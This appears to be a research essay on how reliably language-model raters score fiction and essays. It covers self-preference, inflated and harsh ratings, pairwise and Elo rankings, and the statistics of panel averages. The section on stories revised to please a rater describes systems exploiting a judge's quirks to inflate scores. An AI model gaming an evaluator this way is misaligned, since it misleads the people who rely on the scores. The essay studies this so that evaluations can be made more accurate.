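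A preference for predictable text would explain why a preference for machine text and self-preference so often look alike. If a rater favours predictable text, and models trained on similar material find similar text predictable, it will overrate writing from all of them and may overrate its own slightly more. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which didn't supply the token probabilities. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because GPT-4 had the strongest apparent self-preference of all the models.

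GPT-4 may also favour its own replies less than it appears to. Wataoka and colleagues calculate its bias by taking the share of votes for GPT-4 that it agrees with, 94.5%, and subtracting the share of votes against GPT-4 that it agrees with, 42.5%, which gives 0.520. If GPT-4 wrote the better reply in 90 out of 100 pairs, and voters picked the better reply nine times out of ten, GPT-4 would get 82 votes, 81 of them deserved, and its rivals would get 18, only nine of them deserved. An unbiased rater that always picked the better reply would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, so its measured bias would be 0.49. In the data, GPT-4 did win 1,960 of its 2,238 comparisons with other models.

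The evidence from fiction for the familiarity explanation is mixed. Tutone and colleagues found that Llama scored stories with lower perplexity higher on all eleven qualities, even originality and surprise. But they pooled machine and human stories, and the same correlation would appear if machine stories had lower perplexity and got higher scores for some other reason. Among the machine stories alone, the correlation was very weak and went the other way. That is not strong evidence against the explanation, because nearly all of those stories had top marks, so their scores varied little.

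Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether model raters favour text that resembles their own by comparing two small model families at different stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. To check that the models could judge stories at each stage, the researchers also paired intact stories with ruined ones, such as stories with their words shuffled or with only the first sentence left. They found that later training made the models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing. If raters simply favoured text like their own, the two should have changed together. Models might still acquire a preference for predictable text in their initial training, and ten prompts and two small families are a narrow basis for conclusions about the models that researchers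 now use as raters.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Roytburg and colleagues' substitution could work for fiction with two changes. Readers rather than other models would have to decide which story is inferior, and people would have to write some of the substitutes. Human writers and models from several companies would write stories of similar length to the same prompts, and readers would compare them without knowing who wrote them. Readers and model raters would all read the stories in their original language.

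For each prompt, the researcher would find a human story that readers preferred to the rater's own, and record how often the rater chose its own anyway. The researcher would then replace the rater's story with others that readers had ranked below the same human story by about the same margin. The results might be:

| Author of the story that readers liked less | How often the rater chooses it |
|---|---|
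| The rater itself | 60% |
| A model from the rater's family | 57% |
| Another company's model | 55% |
| Another person | 35% |

An unbiased rater would have the same percentage in every row, even if it made many mistakes. Here the 3-point drop from the first row to the second is self-preference, the next 2 points are family preference, and the 20-point difference between the last two rows is preference for machine text. With a separate verdict for each prompt, a study would need about 200 prompts to measure the 20-point difference to within 10 points either way, and about 2,000 to measure the 3-point difference to within 3 points. A typical story study is therefore far too small to detect self-preference of that size.

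Noise in the readers' rankings can distort the matching. If the machine stories are usually better than the human ones, a machine story with a low ranking is more likely to have been ranked too low by chance, and a rater that prefers it to an equally ranked human story may be right. To check for this, the researcher could use half of the readers to choose the stories and the other half to confirm that the margins are equal. Experts and general readers would also need separate analyses because, as *The Reader is the Metric* points out, lay readers often prefer AI text.

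To help identify the cause, researchers could have another model rephrase each human story sentence by sentence, keeping the plot, and then have both the rater and human readers score the two versions. If the rater's scores rise and the readers' don't, the rater is overvaluing the rephrased prose. With an open-weight rater, researchers could also measure how much each rewrite lowered the perplexity and check whether scores rose most where the text became most predictable. In a separate call, they could ask the rater whether a person or a machine wrote each story. If the rater favoured the machine stories that it attributed to people just as strongly, that would rule out recognition as the cause.

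## Why story ratings are inflated, and when they are not

A story's rating is inflated if it is higher than the story merits under the stated standard. For a batch of first drafts, an average of 4.6 out of 5 is probably inflated if a 5 means that a leading magazine would print the story, but it may be fair if a 5 means only that the story has no obvious faults.

Suppose a rubric defines a 3 as a competent story and a 4 as one that a magazine would print. A story that a strict editor would give a 3 could still end up with a 4.4 for any of four reasons.

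A lenient rater may notice the same faults as the editor but score them less harshly. Hurried reading also inflates ratings, because the rater misses the faults. Surge AI, which has its own writing leaderboard to promote, describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. It reports that casual users miss such inconsistencies and reward impressive-looking prose.

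The scale points may be vague. If the rubric describes a 4 only as "good" and a 5 as "excellent", raters have to supply their own standard, and they may give a 5 to a story that is excellent only by chatbot standards.

Ratings may be high because many of the rubric's criteria are easy to meet. A story that gets 5 for spelling, grammar, cohesion and fit to the prompt, but 2 for originality, averages 4.4 even if every score is correct.

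Ratings can also be inflated when a writer or program repeatedly revises a story to raise its score, checking the score along the way. This can happen even if the rater scores ordinary stories fairly.

### Easy criteria raise human scores too

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, reanalysed a study in which three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays. GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, all now outdated, wrote six each. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points, and the machine essays averaged 71.79 against the students' 53.44. The difference breaks down like this:

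| Criterion | Machine essays minus student essays |
|---|---|
| Spelling | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria on which the machines led | +8.53 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |
| Creativity of expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creativity of content | −3.06 |
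| **Total** | **+18.35** |

All three readers gave each of the 24 machine essays full marks for spelling, and 70 of the 72 register ratings were also at the maximum. These two formal criteria make up 44.7% of the gap.

The spelling scores are probably right, since language models spell well. The inflation comes from treating the total as a measure of good writing when much of it measures something every current model does easily. The rubric gave half its points to expression, which includes spelling and register, whereas the official Korean framework the readers drew on gives it 10 out of 45.

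The rubric also applied the same criteria to elementary, middle and high school essays. The models were told to write at each of these levels, but an essay meant to sound like a young child's still earned full marks for adult spelling. The models' lead was 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high school level.

Easy criteria don't explain the whole gap. Without spelling and register, the machine essays would still lead by about ten points. For the students to draw level, creativity of content would have to count about seven times as much as it did. The students' lead on creativity is also uncertain, because it is based on six essays and the readers barely agreed about it. On the two creativity criteria and natural phrasing, the intraclass correlation for a single reader was between 0.09 and 0.19, compared with 0.61 for the total. The readers had also helped to write the rubric after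 learning which essays in an earlier batch were by machines, so they may have chosen some criteria because machine writing did badly on them.

Calibration on double-scored texts does not remove this kind of inflation if the human readers use the same rubric as the model, because the human scores include the same easy points.

Rubrics for fiction can have this problem too. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version of a benchmark in which each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven model raters then scored each story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions, six about aspects of craft, such as plot and originality, and ten about how well the story integrated each element. If all 16 count equally, a story with 6s for craft and 9s for the elements averages 7.9. A reader might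 take that average as a rating of the story's craft, although the scores for following instructions raised it from 6.

### Model raters that are too harsh

Model raters can also score too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human raters on seven sets of texts scored in ordered levels. Four sets are dialogue, two are answers to users' questions or requests, one is learners' essays, and none is fiction. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower average scores than people did. So did Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

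The models scored furthest below people on the essays, where they also used a much narrower range of scores. Of the human scores, 36.3% were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for any of these models. Gemini exactly matched the human score 29.8% of the time and Luna 14.1%, while one human rater matched the average of the others 51.4% of the time. The models still scored more harshly than people when asked to reason at greater length, and so did each company's more expensive model.

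Part of the gap arises because Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the raters' average to the nearest level, with halves rounded up, so an essay with a 3 and a 4 counted as a 4. Halfway cases made up 46.8% of the essay ratings, and rounding them up raised the average human score by about 0.23 of a level. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was 0.46 of a level too severe compared with the rounded scores, 0.23 compared with the unrounded averages, and not severe at all when halves were rounded down. The other raters were probably much further off, since they used the top two levels less than half as often as the Decider did.

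Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the models were not given. For example, the top level for grammar was labelled "native-like". A trained rater may know that an essay with a few slips still qualifies, while a model may apply the label literally. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that a shared reluctance to award top marks would produce the same pattern. They suggest giving the models a sample essay for each level, which would help show which explanation is right, but they have not tried it.

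If they are right, vague scale points can lower scores as well as raise them. Llama 3.3 70B was only slightly lenient on Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, but it gave every machine story in Tutone and colleagues' study a 5 for overall creativity. A 5 there required only clear evidence of creativity, which is much easier to achieve than sounding like a native speaker. The texts also differed, so the wording of the scale can't explain all of the difference in leniency. Still, the contrast makes it hard to argue that model raters are inherently lenient.

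### Stories revised to please a rater

Revision can inflate a rating even when the rater has no overall bias. Suppose a program writes 100 drafts of a story and keeps the one with the highest score. The winning draft is likely to be better than average, but it is also likely to be one that the rater happened to overrate. If quality and the rater's errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, with variances σ_q² and σ_e², the expected inflation of the winner is:

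inflation = *E*(*n*) × σ_e² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

Here *E*(*n*) is the average maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten drafts and 2.51 for a hundred. If the drafts have an average quality of 3.0 out of 5, and quality and rating error both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of ten drafts will score about 4.1 but have a quality of about 3.5. The highest-scoring of a hundred will score about 4.8 but have a quality of about 3.9. Choosing from more drafts improves the story but also widens the gap between its score and its quality. A program that revises its drafts can inflate scores even more, because it can learn what the rater overvalues and add more of it.

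In February 2026, a developer presented six stories as close to the best that AI could write. Each had gone through hundreds of edits, ratings, comparisons and debates by a panel of leading language models. Models that had taken no part in the revision also rated the stories highly. A reader objected that the stories were "super LLM-y in a bad way" and asked whether "best possible" meant anything more than that models rated them highly. The developer replied that these were indeed the kind of stories that models rate highest.

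Using outside raters was sensible because they could catch a story that exploited one panel's quirks, but they couldn't detect a taste that all the models share. The developer also said that the stories had to include ten elements, which almost never produces something a person would enjoy, but that models did not rate a story without this constraint any higher. If that is true, the raters' scores did not reflect something that spoils a story for people. The human evidence is thin, though, because it consists of one reader's reaction and the developer's own opinion, and the reader knew that models had written the stories.

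The 2026 Unslop contest, run by a company called Hyperstition, tried to produce machine fiction that people would admire. Hyperstition asked applicants what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. *Machining Friction*, by an entrant called rhorst, quotes the organisers' message to those who got through, according to which a hundred people were eliminated in one round and more in a second. Each remaining entrant got a subscription to Claude or another model, and had until 30 April to build a system that would write a story of under 10,000 words without human editing. The *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* contains twelve files dated 30 April and six finalists' files dated 6 June, most by people who also have an April entry. The judges seem to have picked finalists from the April stories and then considered a new or revised story from each. The contest therefore ranked entries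 by elimination, and its result doesn't show how good the winner is on any fixed scale.

In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a literary critic who had started reading the results thought the work was not slop but "also not especially good", and said the same of much human fiction. But ChatGPT rated the work very highly. The critic quotes the writer Gwern, who thought the best entries were worth reading and might be worth rereading if carefully edited.

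The critic gives neither ChatGPT's score nor the prompt, so we know that ChatGPT and the critic disagreed, but not by how much. We also can't tell whether revision caused the high rating. The rules let entrants have models criticise and rewrite a draft as often as they liked, but ChatGPT may simply be lenient towards stories of this kind.

Machine fiction can also have weaknesses that a rubric doesn't cover. One, according to rhorst, is that its parts are replaceable. A story that OpenAI's Sam Altman published in 2025 contains the line "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts". When rhorst asked ChatGPT for alternatives, it gave eleven, including "a republic of voices" and "a congress of whispers", and rhorst thinks any of them would have worked equally well. A rater using a rubric that awards points for striking imagery would have no reason to score the twelve versions differently.

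Other weaknesses become visible only when a rater compares many stories. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, networked quotes Gwern's observation that many entries can be read as allegories about chatbots, which most judges did not notice while reading the semifinalists. Some people in the discussion that followed couldn't find the allegory in "The Tallyman", one of Gwern's examples, so the pattern may depend partly on the reader. If it is real, someone who scores one story at a time will overrate the originality of each.

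### Testing whether a rater can tell good writers from bad

One remedy is to test the rater before trusting its scores, as EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* does for creative writing. In its first version, a model rater scores 19 pieces by each of 19 language models on 36 narrow criteria, giving almost 13,000 scores. Judgemark then averages four measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two are Pearson and Kendall correlations between the rater's average scores for the 19 models and those models' results on an emotional intelligence test and in Chatbot Arena's user votes. Another is the standard deviation of the 19 averages, which falls when the rater scores all the models within a narrow range.

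The fourth is the F-statistic, which compares differences between writers with differences among pieces by the same writer. With *n* pieces per writer:

*F* = *n* × (variance of the writers' averages) / (average variance within each writer's pieces)

If the writers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each writer's pieces vary around that writer's average with a standard deviation of 1, *F* is 19 × 0.25 / 1, or 4.75. A rater who can't tell the writers apart would get an *F* of about 1.

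Judgemark is a useful test for compression, since a rater that gives nearly everything the same score will do badly on it. It doesn't test for leniency, because adding a point to every score changes none of the four measures unless some scores hit the top of the scale. It also can't reveal a preference for machine text over human text, because all 19 writers are models. A high correlation with Chatbot Arena shows that the rater orders models roughly as chat users do, but readers of fiction might order them differently. Judgemark reports how much a rater favours its own work and that of its model family, but warns that these figures come from small samples.

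### Comparing stories instead of grading them

Pairwise comparison eliminates both leniency and the problem of vague scale points. A rater who overrates every story by a point does so for both stories in a pair, so the extra point can't affect which one wins.

Mazur's benchmark made this change. Epoch AI froze its copy at the August 2025 version, which graded 50 models from 0 to 10. In later versions, model raters compare two stories written for the same ten elements, and the benchmark computes Thurstone ratings from the results. These work much like Bradley–Terry scores but use a normal curve to convert the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning.

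But the ratings, like Bradley–Terry scores, have no fixed level, because the benchmark sets zero at the average of the models being compared. Suppose three models have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and a much stronger model joins, four points above the middle one. The average of the four would be 1 on the old scale, so re-centring gives the new model a rating of 3 and the others 0, −1 and −2. Each older model's rating falls by a point even though its stories are the same. Epoch AI therefore can't use the benchmark's new ratings in its index of AI capabilities, which needs scores with a stable meaning.

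EQ-Bench also turns pairwise results into ratings for its role-play test, using the Bradley–Terry model and reporting the ratings on the Elo scale from chess. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, EQ-Bench's fiction test of the same name has each model write three responses to each of 32 prompts, and combines rubric scores with Elo ratings from pairwise comparisons. The comparisons can separate strong models whose rubric scores bunch together near the top, but they don't correct the inflated rubric scores.

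Mixing the two kinds of number in one ranking can also mislead readers. LLM Stats ranks Grok 4.1 Thinking first with 1,721.9, Grok 4.1 second with 1,708.6, and a Qwen3 model third with 87.5. The first two numbers are clearly Elo ratings and the third appears to be a rubric score, so the Qwen3 model's rank is meaningless. The gap between the two Groks is also easy to misread. Elo ratings usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, rescaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 13.3 points therefore corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons.

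Comparison doesn't remove the other causes of inflation. In the Korean study, the machine essay had the higher total in 47 of the 48 pairings with student essays from the same school level. Reporting a 98% win rate instead of an 18-point lead would have hidden the influence of the easy criteria without reducing it. A story revised to please a rater will also win comparisons judged by that rater.

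A rater's preference for machine text also affects which story wins a comparison. Suppose a human story deserves a 3.4 and a machine story a 3.2, and the rater adds one point to everything and another half point to machine writing. The machine story then wins, 4.7 to 4.4. The full point makes no difference because both stories get it, but the half point changes the winner. When both stories are by models, as in Mazur's benchmark, a bonus that is the same for all machine writing cancels too, so a rater can rank models correctly even though it would be unfair to human writers. A preference for one model's style doesn't cancel, and Creative Writing v3 uses a Claude model as its rater without correcting for any preference the model may have for its own output.

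Rankings can also look reliable when the model raters behind them don't follow their rubrics. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), which isn't about fiction, checks how well raters' overall verdicts follow from their own scores on the separate criteria. It finds that many widely used model raters don't apply the rubrics they are given, and that converting their verdicts into Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings hides this by producing "nice-looking" rankings. Readers can't detect the problem if only the ratings are published.

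### Scoring against a reference story

Comparing stories with each other loses information about how good each one is. A rater can recover some of it by reading the new story beside a reference story whose quality people have already judged. Judgemark does something similar by including an exemplar response in its prompt along with the piece to be scored.

Two systems are easiest to tell apart when the reference they are compared against is close to them in quality. If they differ by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale and the reference is halfway between them, the weaker system beats it 38% of the time and the stronger 62%, a difference that is easy to measure. If the reference is a masterpiece, four points above the weaker system and three above the stronger, they beat it 2% and 5% of the time, and a study would need far more comparisons to tell them apart. A very weak reference causes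 the same problem because both systems beat it almost every time.

The choice of rater can matter just as much. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat questions, Gemini 2.5 has a win rate of 79.0% with one model rater and 49.1% with another, and drops from second place to eighth. The questions and answers are the same in both cases, so using a fixed benchmark isn't enough to make scores stable.

Several reference stories work better than one. A researcher could choose stories that readers rated 2, 3, 4 and 5 on average, and have the model compare each new story with all of them. A story that usually beats the 3 and loses to the 4 belongs between them on the readers' scale. This would address both leniency and vague scale points, because the reference stories show what each point means. Rao and Callison-Burch propose a similar method for essays.

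But the result depends on who wrote the references. A rater with a half-point preference for machine text will place a machine story that deserves a 3.2 at about 3.7 if people wrote all the references. If models wrote them all, the preference cancels out for machine stories, but the rater will place a human story that deserves a 3.4 at about 2.9. A study that includes both kinds of author therefore needs one set of references by people and one by models, both scored by the same readers. It should also keep the references private, because a developer who knows them can train a system to beat those particular stories.

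## What an average rating above a threshold can and cannot show

A threshold for the average rating, such as at least 4 out of 5, gives a clear result, but the same stories can pass or fail depending on who rates them, how many raters there are, and what they take a 4 to mean.

### Passing by changing the panel

In Tutone and colleagues' study, readers' creativity scores averaged a little above 3 for both human and machine stories, and Llama 3.3 70B's were close to 5 for both. The study keeps the two sets of scores apart, but a researcher who wanted a single number could combine them, and the result would depend on how much weight the readers got:

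| Weight on readers | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| 60% | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| 55% | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| 50% | 4.03 | 4.14 |
| 0% | 4.90 | 5.00 |

With equal weights, both kinds of story pass a threshold of 4, although the readers' average scores for both are more than 0.7 points below it. With 55% of the weight on readers, only the machine stories pass. The readers' own scores for the two kinds differ by a statistically insignificant 0.11, so that result alone does not show that the machines write better.

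Results for the study's other eleven qualities depend just as much on who rates the stories. With readers' ratings alone, neither the human nor the machine stories reached an average of 4 on any of these qualities. If Llama's ratings were given the same weight as the readers', the machine stories would reach that average on nine qualities and the human stories on two.

Pooling the ratings can also set the weights by accident. The study has 441 ratings by readers and, for each quality, 600 by Llama, which scored every story three times. Averaging all 1,041 creativity ratings would give Llama about 58% of the weight and raise the averages to roughly 4.16 and 4.27.

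The difference estimator uses readers' scores to correct a model's scores, which removes the model's leniency. Averaging the two sets of scores with equal weight keeps half of that leniency.

### Three raters and 300 ratings

Suppose three readers each score the same 100 machine stories, and the average is 4.2. Readers differ in severity with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the stories differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.6. Everything else that moves a score, such as taste and mood, has a standard deviation of 0.8. With *J* readers who each score all *N* stories, the variance of the average is:

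variance = σ²(severity) / *J* + σ²(story) / *N* + σ²(residual) / (*J* × *N*)

The three terms are 0.0833, 0.0036 and 0.0021, which add up to 0.089. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.30, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.6 to 4.8. The true average could easily be below 4.

A researcher who treated the 300 ratings as independent would add the three variances together (1.25), divide by 300 and get a standard error of 0.06. The interval would run from 4.07 to 4.33, and the system would seem to pass comfortably. But if the true average were exactly 4.0, a panel of three such readers would still give an average of 4.2 or more about a quarter of the time, whereas the mistaken calculation implies a chance of one in a thousand.

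Even the wider interval is too narrow unless the researcher already knows how much readers differ in severity. A researcher who had to estimate this from the three readers would multiply the standard error by about 4.3 instead of 1.96, and the interval would run from 2.9 to the top of the scale.

Collecting more stories barely helps, because the severity term is divided only by the number of readers. With three readers, the standard error can't fall below 0.5 / √3, or 0.29, even with a million stories. Spreading the work over more readers helps a great deal and need not require more ratings:

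| Panel | Total ratings | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 readers, the same 100 stories each | 300 | 0.30 | 3.62 to 4.78 |
| 3 readers, the same 1,000 stories each | 3,000 | 0.29 | 3.63 to 4.77 |
| 30 readers, 10 of the 100 stories each | 300 | 0.12 | 3.97 to 4.43 |
| 100 readers, 3 of the 100 stories each | 300 | 0.09 | 4.02 to 4.38 |

Only the last panel's interval lies entirely above 4. But each of its raters sees just three stories, so they have little to compare each one with, and their severity may vary more than if they had read a hundred.

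Rater severity adds uncertainty only if the claim is about readers in general. If a magazine's three editors choose every story, their severity is part of the magazine's standard. Without the severity term, the standard error is 0.08, and an average of 4.2 clears a threshold of 4 even allowing for that error. A report that a system "scored 4.2" should therefore state whether the score describes these raters or all raters like them.

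The same arithmetic limits comparisons between systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgements of answers to general chat questions, with no fiction among the test sets. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers from 0 to 5. A judge's overall severity cancels out of a comparison, but a particular liking for one system doesn't. That liking is the same on every question, so adding questions can't average it out. With one judge and unlimited questions, the smallest difference between two systems that a study could reliably detect is:

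smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2σ²(system × judge))

Here σ²(system × judge) is the variance from individual judges favoring particular systems. On Anand's four sets of questions, the result ranged from 0.40 to 1.09 points. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, so a panel of current models would probably do better. But comparing a system with a threshold involves more error than comparing two systems, because the judge's overall severity doesn't cancel out.

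### Repeated calls and additional models

Ten calls to one model produce ten scores, but the model is equally severe in all of them. Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, give an idea of how little the extra calls contribute. Differences in severity between models had a variance of 4,048 there, and differences between repeated calls to the same model had a variance of 1,877. If differences between essay topics are left aside, those figures imply the following standard errors for the average of 100 essays:

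| Scores per essay | Standard error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| One model, one call | 65.1 |
| One model, ten calls | 65.0 |
| Ten models, one call each | 23.4 |

The last row assumes that the models' severities are independent. The errors of Kohli's nine models correlated at 0.39. If the severities of models rating stories correlated as strongly and had a standard deviation of 0.5, adding models could never reduce the standard error below √(0.39 × 0.25), or 0.31, which is about what three independent readers would give.

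Stored responses can also make models look more consistent than they are. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned an exact copy of an earlier response, because the service that relayed the calls had stored it.

Hossain and colleagues give a real example of a result that is significant only when calculated incorrectly. Ten open-weight models each voted on 100 pairs of chatbot replies. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gives a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gives 1.52, which is not significant. Even the second calculation doesn't correct for a preference that all ten models share on every pair.

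### Unequal steps on the scale

An average treats a 3 and a 5 as equivalent to two 4s. This is correct only if the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which is seldom plausible for fiction rubrics. On the originality scale in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a 3 is a balanced mix of familiar and fresh ideas, a 4 is "refreshingly different with clever elements", and a 5 is "exceptionally creative and surprising or inspiring throughout". The step from 4 to 5 looks much harder than the step from 3 to 4. If a 5 were worth 6, a system whose stories were rated half 3s and half 5s would be better than one whose stories were all rated 4, though both average 4.0.

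Scores like these are ordinal data, meaning that their order is meaningful but the distances between them are unknown. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, as such rating scales are usually called. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as evenly spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can make an analysis find differences that don't exist, miss ones that do, or reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem.

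They recommend an ordered-probit model. It assumes that each story has an underlying quality that can take any value, that these qualities follow a bell curve, and that cut-off points convert quality into scores. Suppose a story gets a 5 if its quality is above 4.5, a 4 if it is between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on down the scale. Two systems could then come out like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
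| Average underlying quality | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of quality | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Average score | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Stories scored 5 | 27% | 50% |
| Stories scored 4 or 5 | 92% | 69% |
| Stories scored 1 or 2 | under 1% | 16% |

System B's stories are better on average than System A's, but System A passes the threshold and System B fails. B's best stories are far above 4.5 in quality but still get only a 5, while its worst stories pull its average rating down. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give a tutorial on fitting ordinal models with free software.

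However, the model doesn't show which system is better. B's higher underlying average depends on the assumed bell curve, since no rater gave a story more than 5. The choice also depends on what the stories are for. An editor who will read a hundred submissions and print one should prefer B, and a parent who wants a reliable bedtime story every night should prefer A. Publishing the share of stories at each score would let both decide, and it requires no statistical model. An average alone isn't enough, because a hundred stories that all score 4 have the same average as 75 that score 5 and 25 that score 1.

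When the score is an average across qualities, an unoriginal story can also pass the threshold by scoring high on easy criteria. Requiring at least a 4 on every quality would prevent this, but it would also reject more good stories, because a story would fail if a rater happened to score it too low on one quality.

### Keeping only the stories that score well

Researchers can also use a threshold to pick stories. This inflates the average score of the chosen stories, just as choosing the best of many drafts inflates that draft's score.

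Suppose a large batch of stories has an average quality of 3.0, with the same standard deviations for quality (0.6) and residual error (0.8) as before. One reader of average severity scores them all, and the researcher keeps those that score 4 or higher. If scores can take any value, the researcher keeps about 16% of the stories, and their scores average 4.5. Their average quality is only 3.5, and fewer than one in five has a quality of 4 or higher. The reader hasn't been lenient, but high scores in this batch come from luck more often than from quality because the errors vary more than the stories' quality does.

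The remedy is to have different raters score the chosen stories again and to report only the new scores. Asking the same model again won't fix the problem, since it will tend to repeat its errors. Sunkavalli found the same effect in reverse. When the Portuguese essays were grouped by their human scores, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of that pattern arises because some of the lowest human scores are too low by chance, and some of the highest are too high. For the English essays, Sunkavalli therefore used one trained rater's scores to form the groups and another's to measure the models' errors.

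Researchers can select panels as well as stories. If a system's true average is 3.8 and the average from a panel of three readers has a standard error of 0.30, each panel has about a one in four chance of rating the system at least 4. Someone who tried five panels, or five sets of models that differ in severity, and reported only the most favourable result would reach 4 about three times in four.

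### Mark Lawrence's reader vote

Having thousands of raters doesn't help if nobody knows what their scores mean. Mark Lawrence's *So ... is AI writing any good?* (2025) describes a blog test of eight very short stories. ChatGPT 5 wrote four of them, and the other four were by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Miles Cameron, who have sold around 15 million books between them. Readers gave each story from one to five stars and were told only that five was best and one was worst.

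Lawrence reports in his follow-up, *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025), that five of the eight stories averaged three stars or more, whereas six of eight scored three or less in a similar test two years earlier. A three-star threshold would therefore have passed most of the stories in the later test, but it is hard to know what level of quality three stars represents. Lawrence thinks that visitors to his blog like books and rate short stories lower, in which case three stars from them might be equivalent to four from people who love short fiction. He concedes that a less generous explanation is that none of the stories was great. The ratings fit both explanations equally well.

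Sampling error is a minor concern here. Even the last story received 1,129 ratings, so if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the standard error of its average would be about 0.04 stars. The larger problem is that only the more persistent readers rated the later stories. Everyone saw the stories in the same order, and about 3,000 people guessed whether a human or a machine had written the first one, but the number of votes fell steadily after that. Readers were also asked to guess the author just before rating each story, which may have led some to mark down stories they suspected a machine had written.

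The comparison with the earlier test is even weaker. A story with exactly three stars counts as both "three or more" and "three or less", so the change could be tiny. The stories, human authors and readers also changed along with the model.

The blog post *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* calls only one of the eight stories, a human one, competently written. It dismisses most of the rest as atrocious, including the readers' favourite, which was by ChatGPT. The critic already knew who had written each story. Even so, a story with a high average rating from one group of readers may not impress anyone else, and Lawrence himself says that the test was not a proper scientific study.

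### Three film plots out of 300

Lu and colleagues' study has the opposite problem, because almost nothing passes its threshold. They took 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, score each plot from 1 to 5 for setting, logic, development and originality. They kept the plots that scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 passed, all of them by people.

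Lu and colleagues labelled every human plot creative and every machine plot uncreative. The rule matched these labels for 153 of the 300 plots, an accuracy of 51%, and they conclude that such raters don't reliably recognise creative ideas.

Claude's scores did separate the human plots from the machine plots. The human plots averaged 2.69 (standard deviation 0.76) and the machine plots averaged 2.02 (standard deviation 0.55). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, Claude would score a random human plot above a random machine plot about 76% of the time, and a threshold halfway between the two averages would classify about 70% of the plots correctly. The threshold of 4 discarded most of this information because nearly all of the scores were far below it.

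The ratings of the 147 "missed" human plots may not be mistakes either. In a separate check on 100 pairs, people found the human plot more creative than the machine plot in 88. This supports the claim that the human plots are better as a group, but not that each one is "refreshingly different", which the rubric requires for a 4. Plenty of real films have predictable plots, and a rater that gives them a 2 or a 3 could be applying the rubric correctly.

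The prompt probably also affected the result. When Lu and colleagues tried simpler scoring prompts, the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. The final prompt described each point on the scale, asked for an analysis before the scores and told the model it was "a rigorous reviewer". Any of these could have made the scoring stricter.

In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama's creativity scores would put all 100 machine stories past a threshold of 4, whereas none of the 150 machine plots passed under Lu and colleagues' rule. The studies rated different texts for different qualities, which may justify some of the gap, but a 4 may not mean the same thing in both. When raters differ in severity, a pass mark can lead to wrong decisions, as it did for the essays wrongly failed in Sunkavalli's audit.

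### When a threshold is informative

Passing a threshold can support a claim such as "readers of this magazine would, on average, consider this system's stories good enough to print" if the scale defines the passing score in those terms. If a 4 means only "good", passing shows just that the raters were willing to call the stories good.

Better instructions may also make the scores more informative. Anand compared a generic 0–5 rubric with the original instructions for the MT-Bench chat questions. The original instructions use a ten-point scale and include model answers for maths, reasoning and coding questions. With the original instructions, real differences between systems accounted for 8.4% of the variation in scores, up from 4.8% with the generic rubric, and the number of judges needed for a conventional level of reliability fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed the wording, the scale and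 the model answers together, so it isn't clear which change helped. Fiction has no model answers, so the gain may be smaller there.

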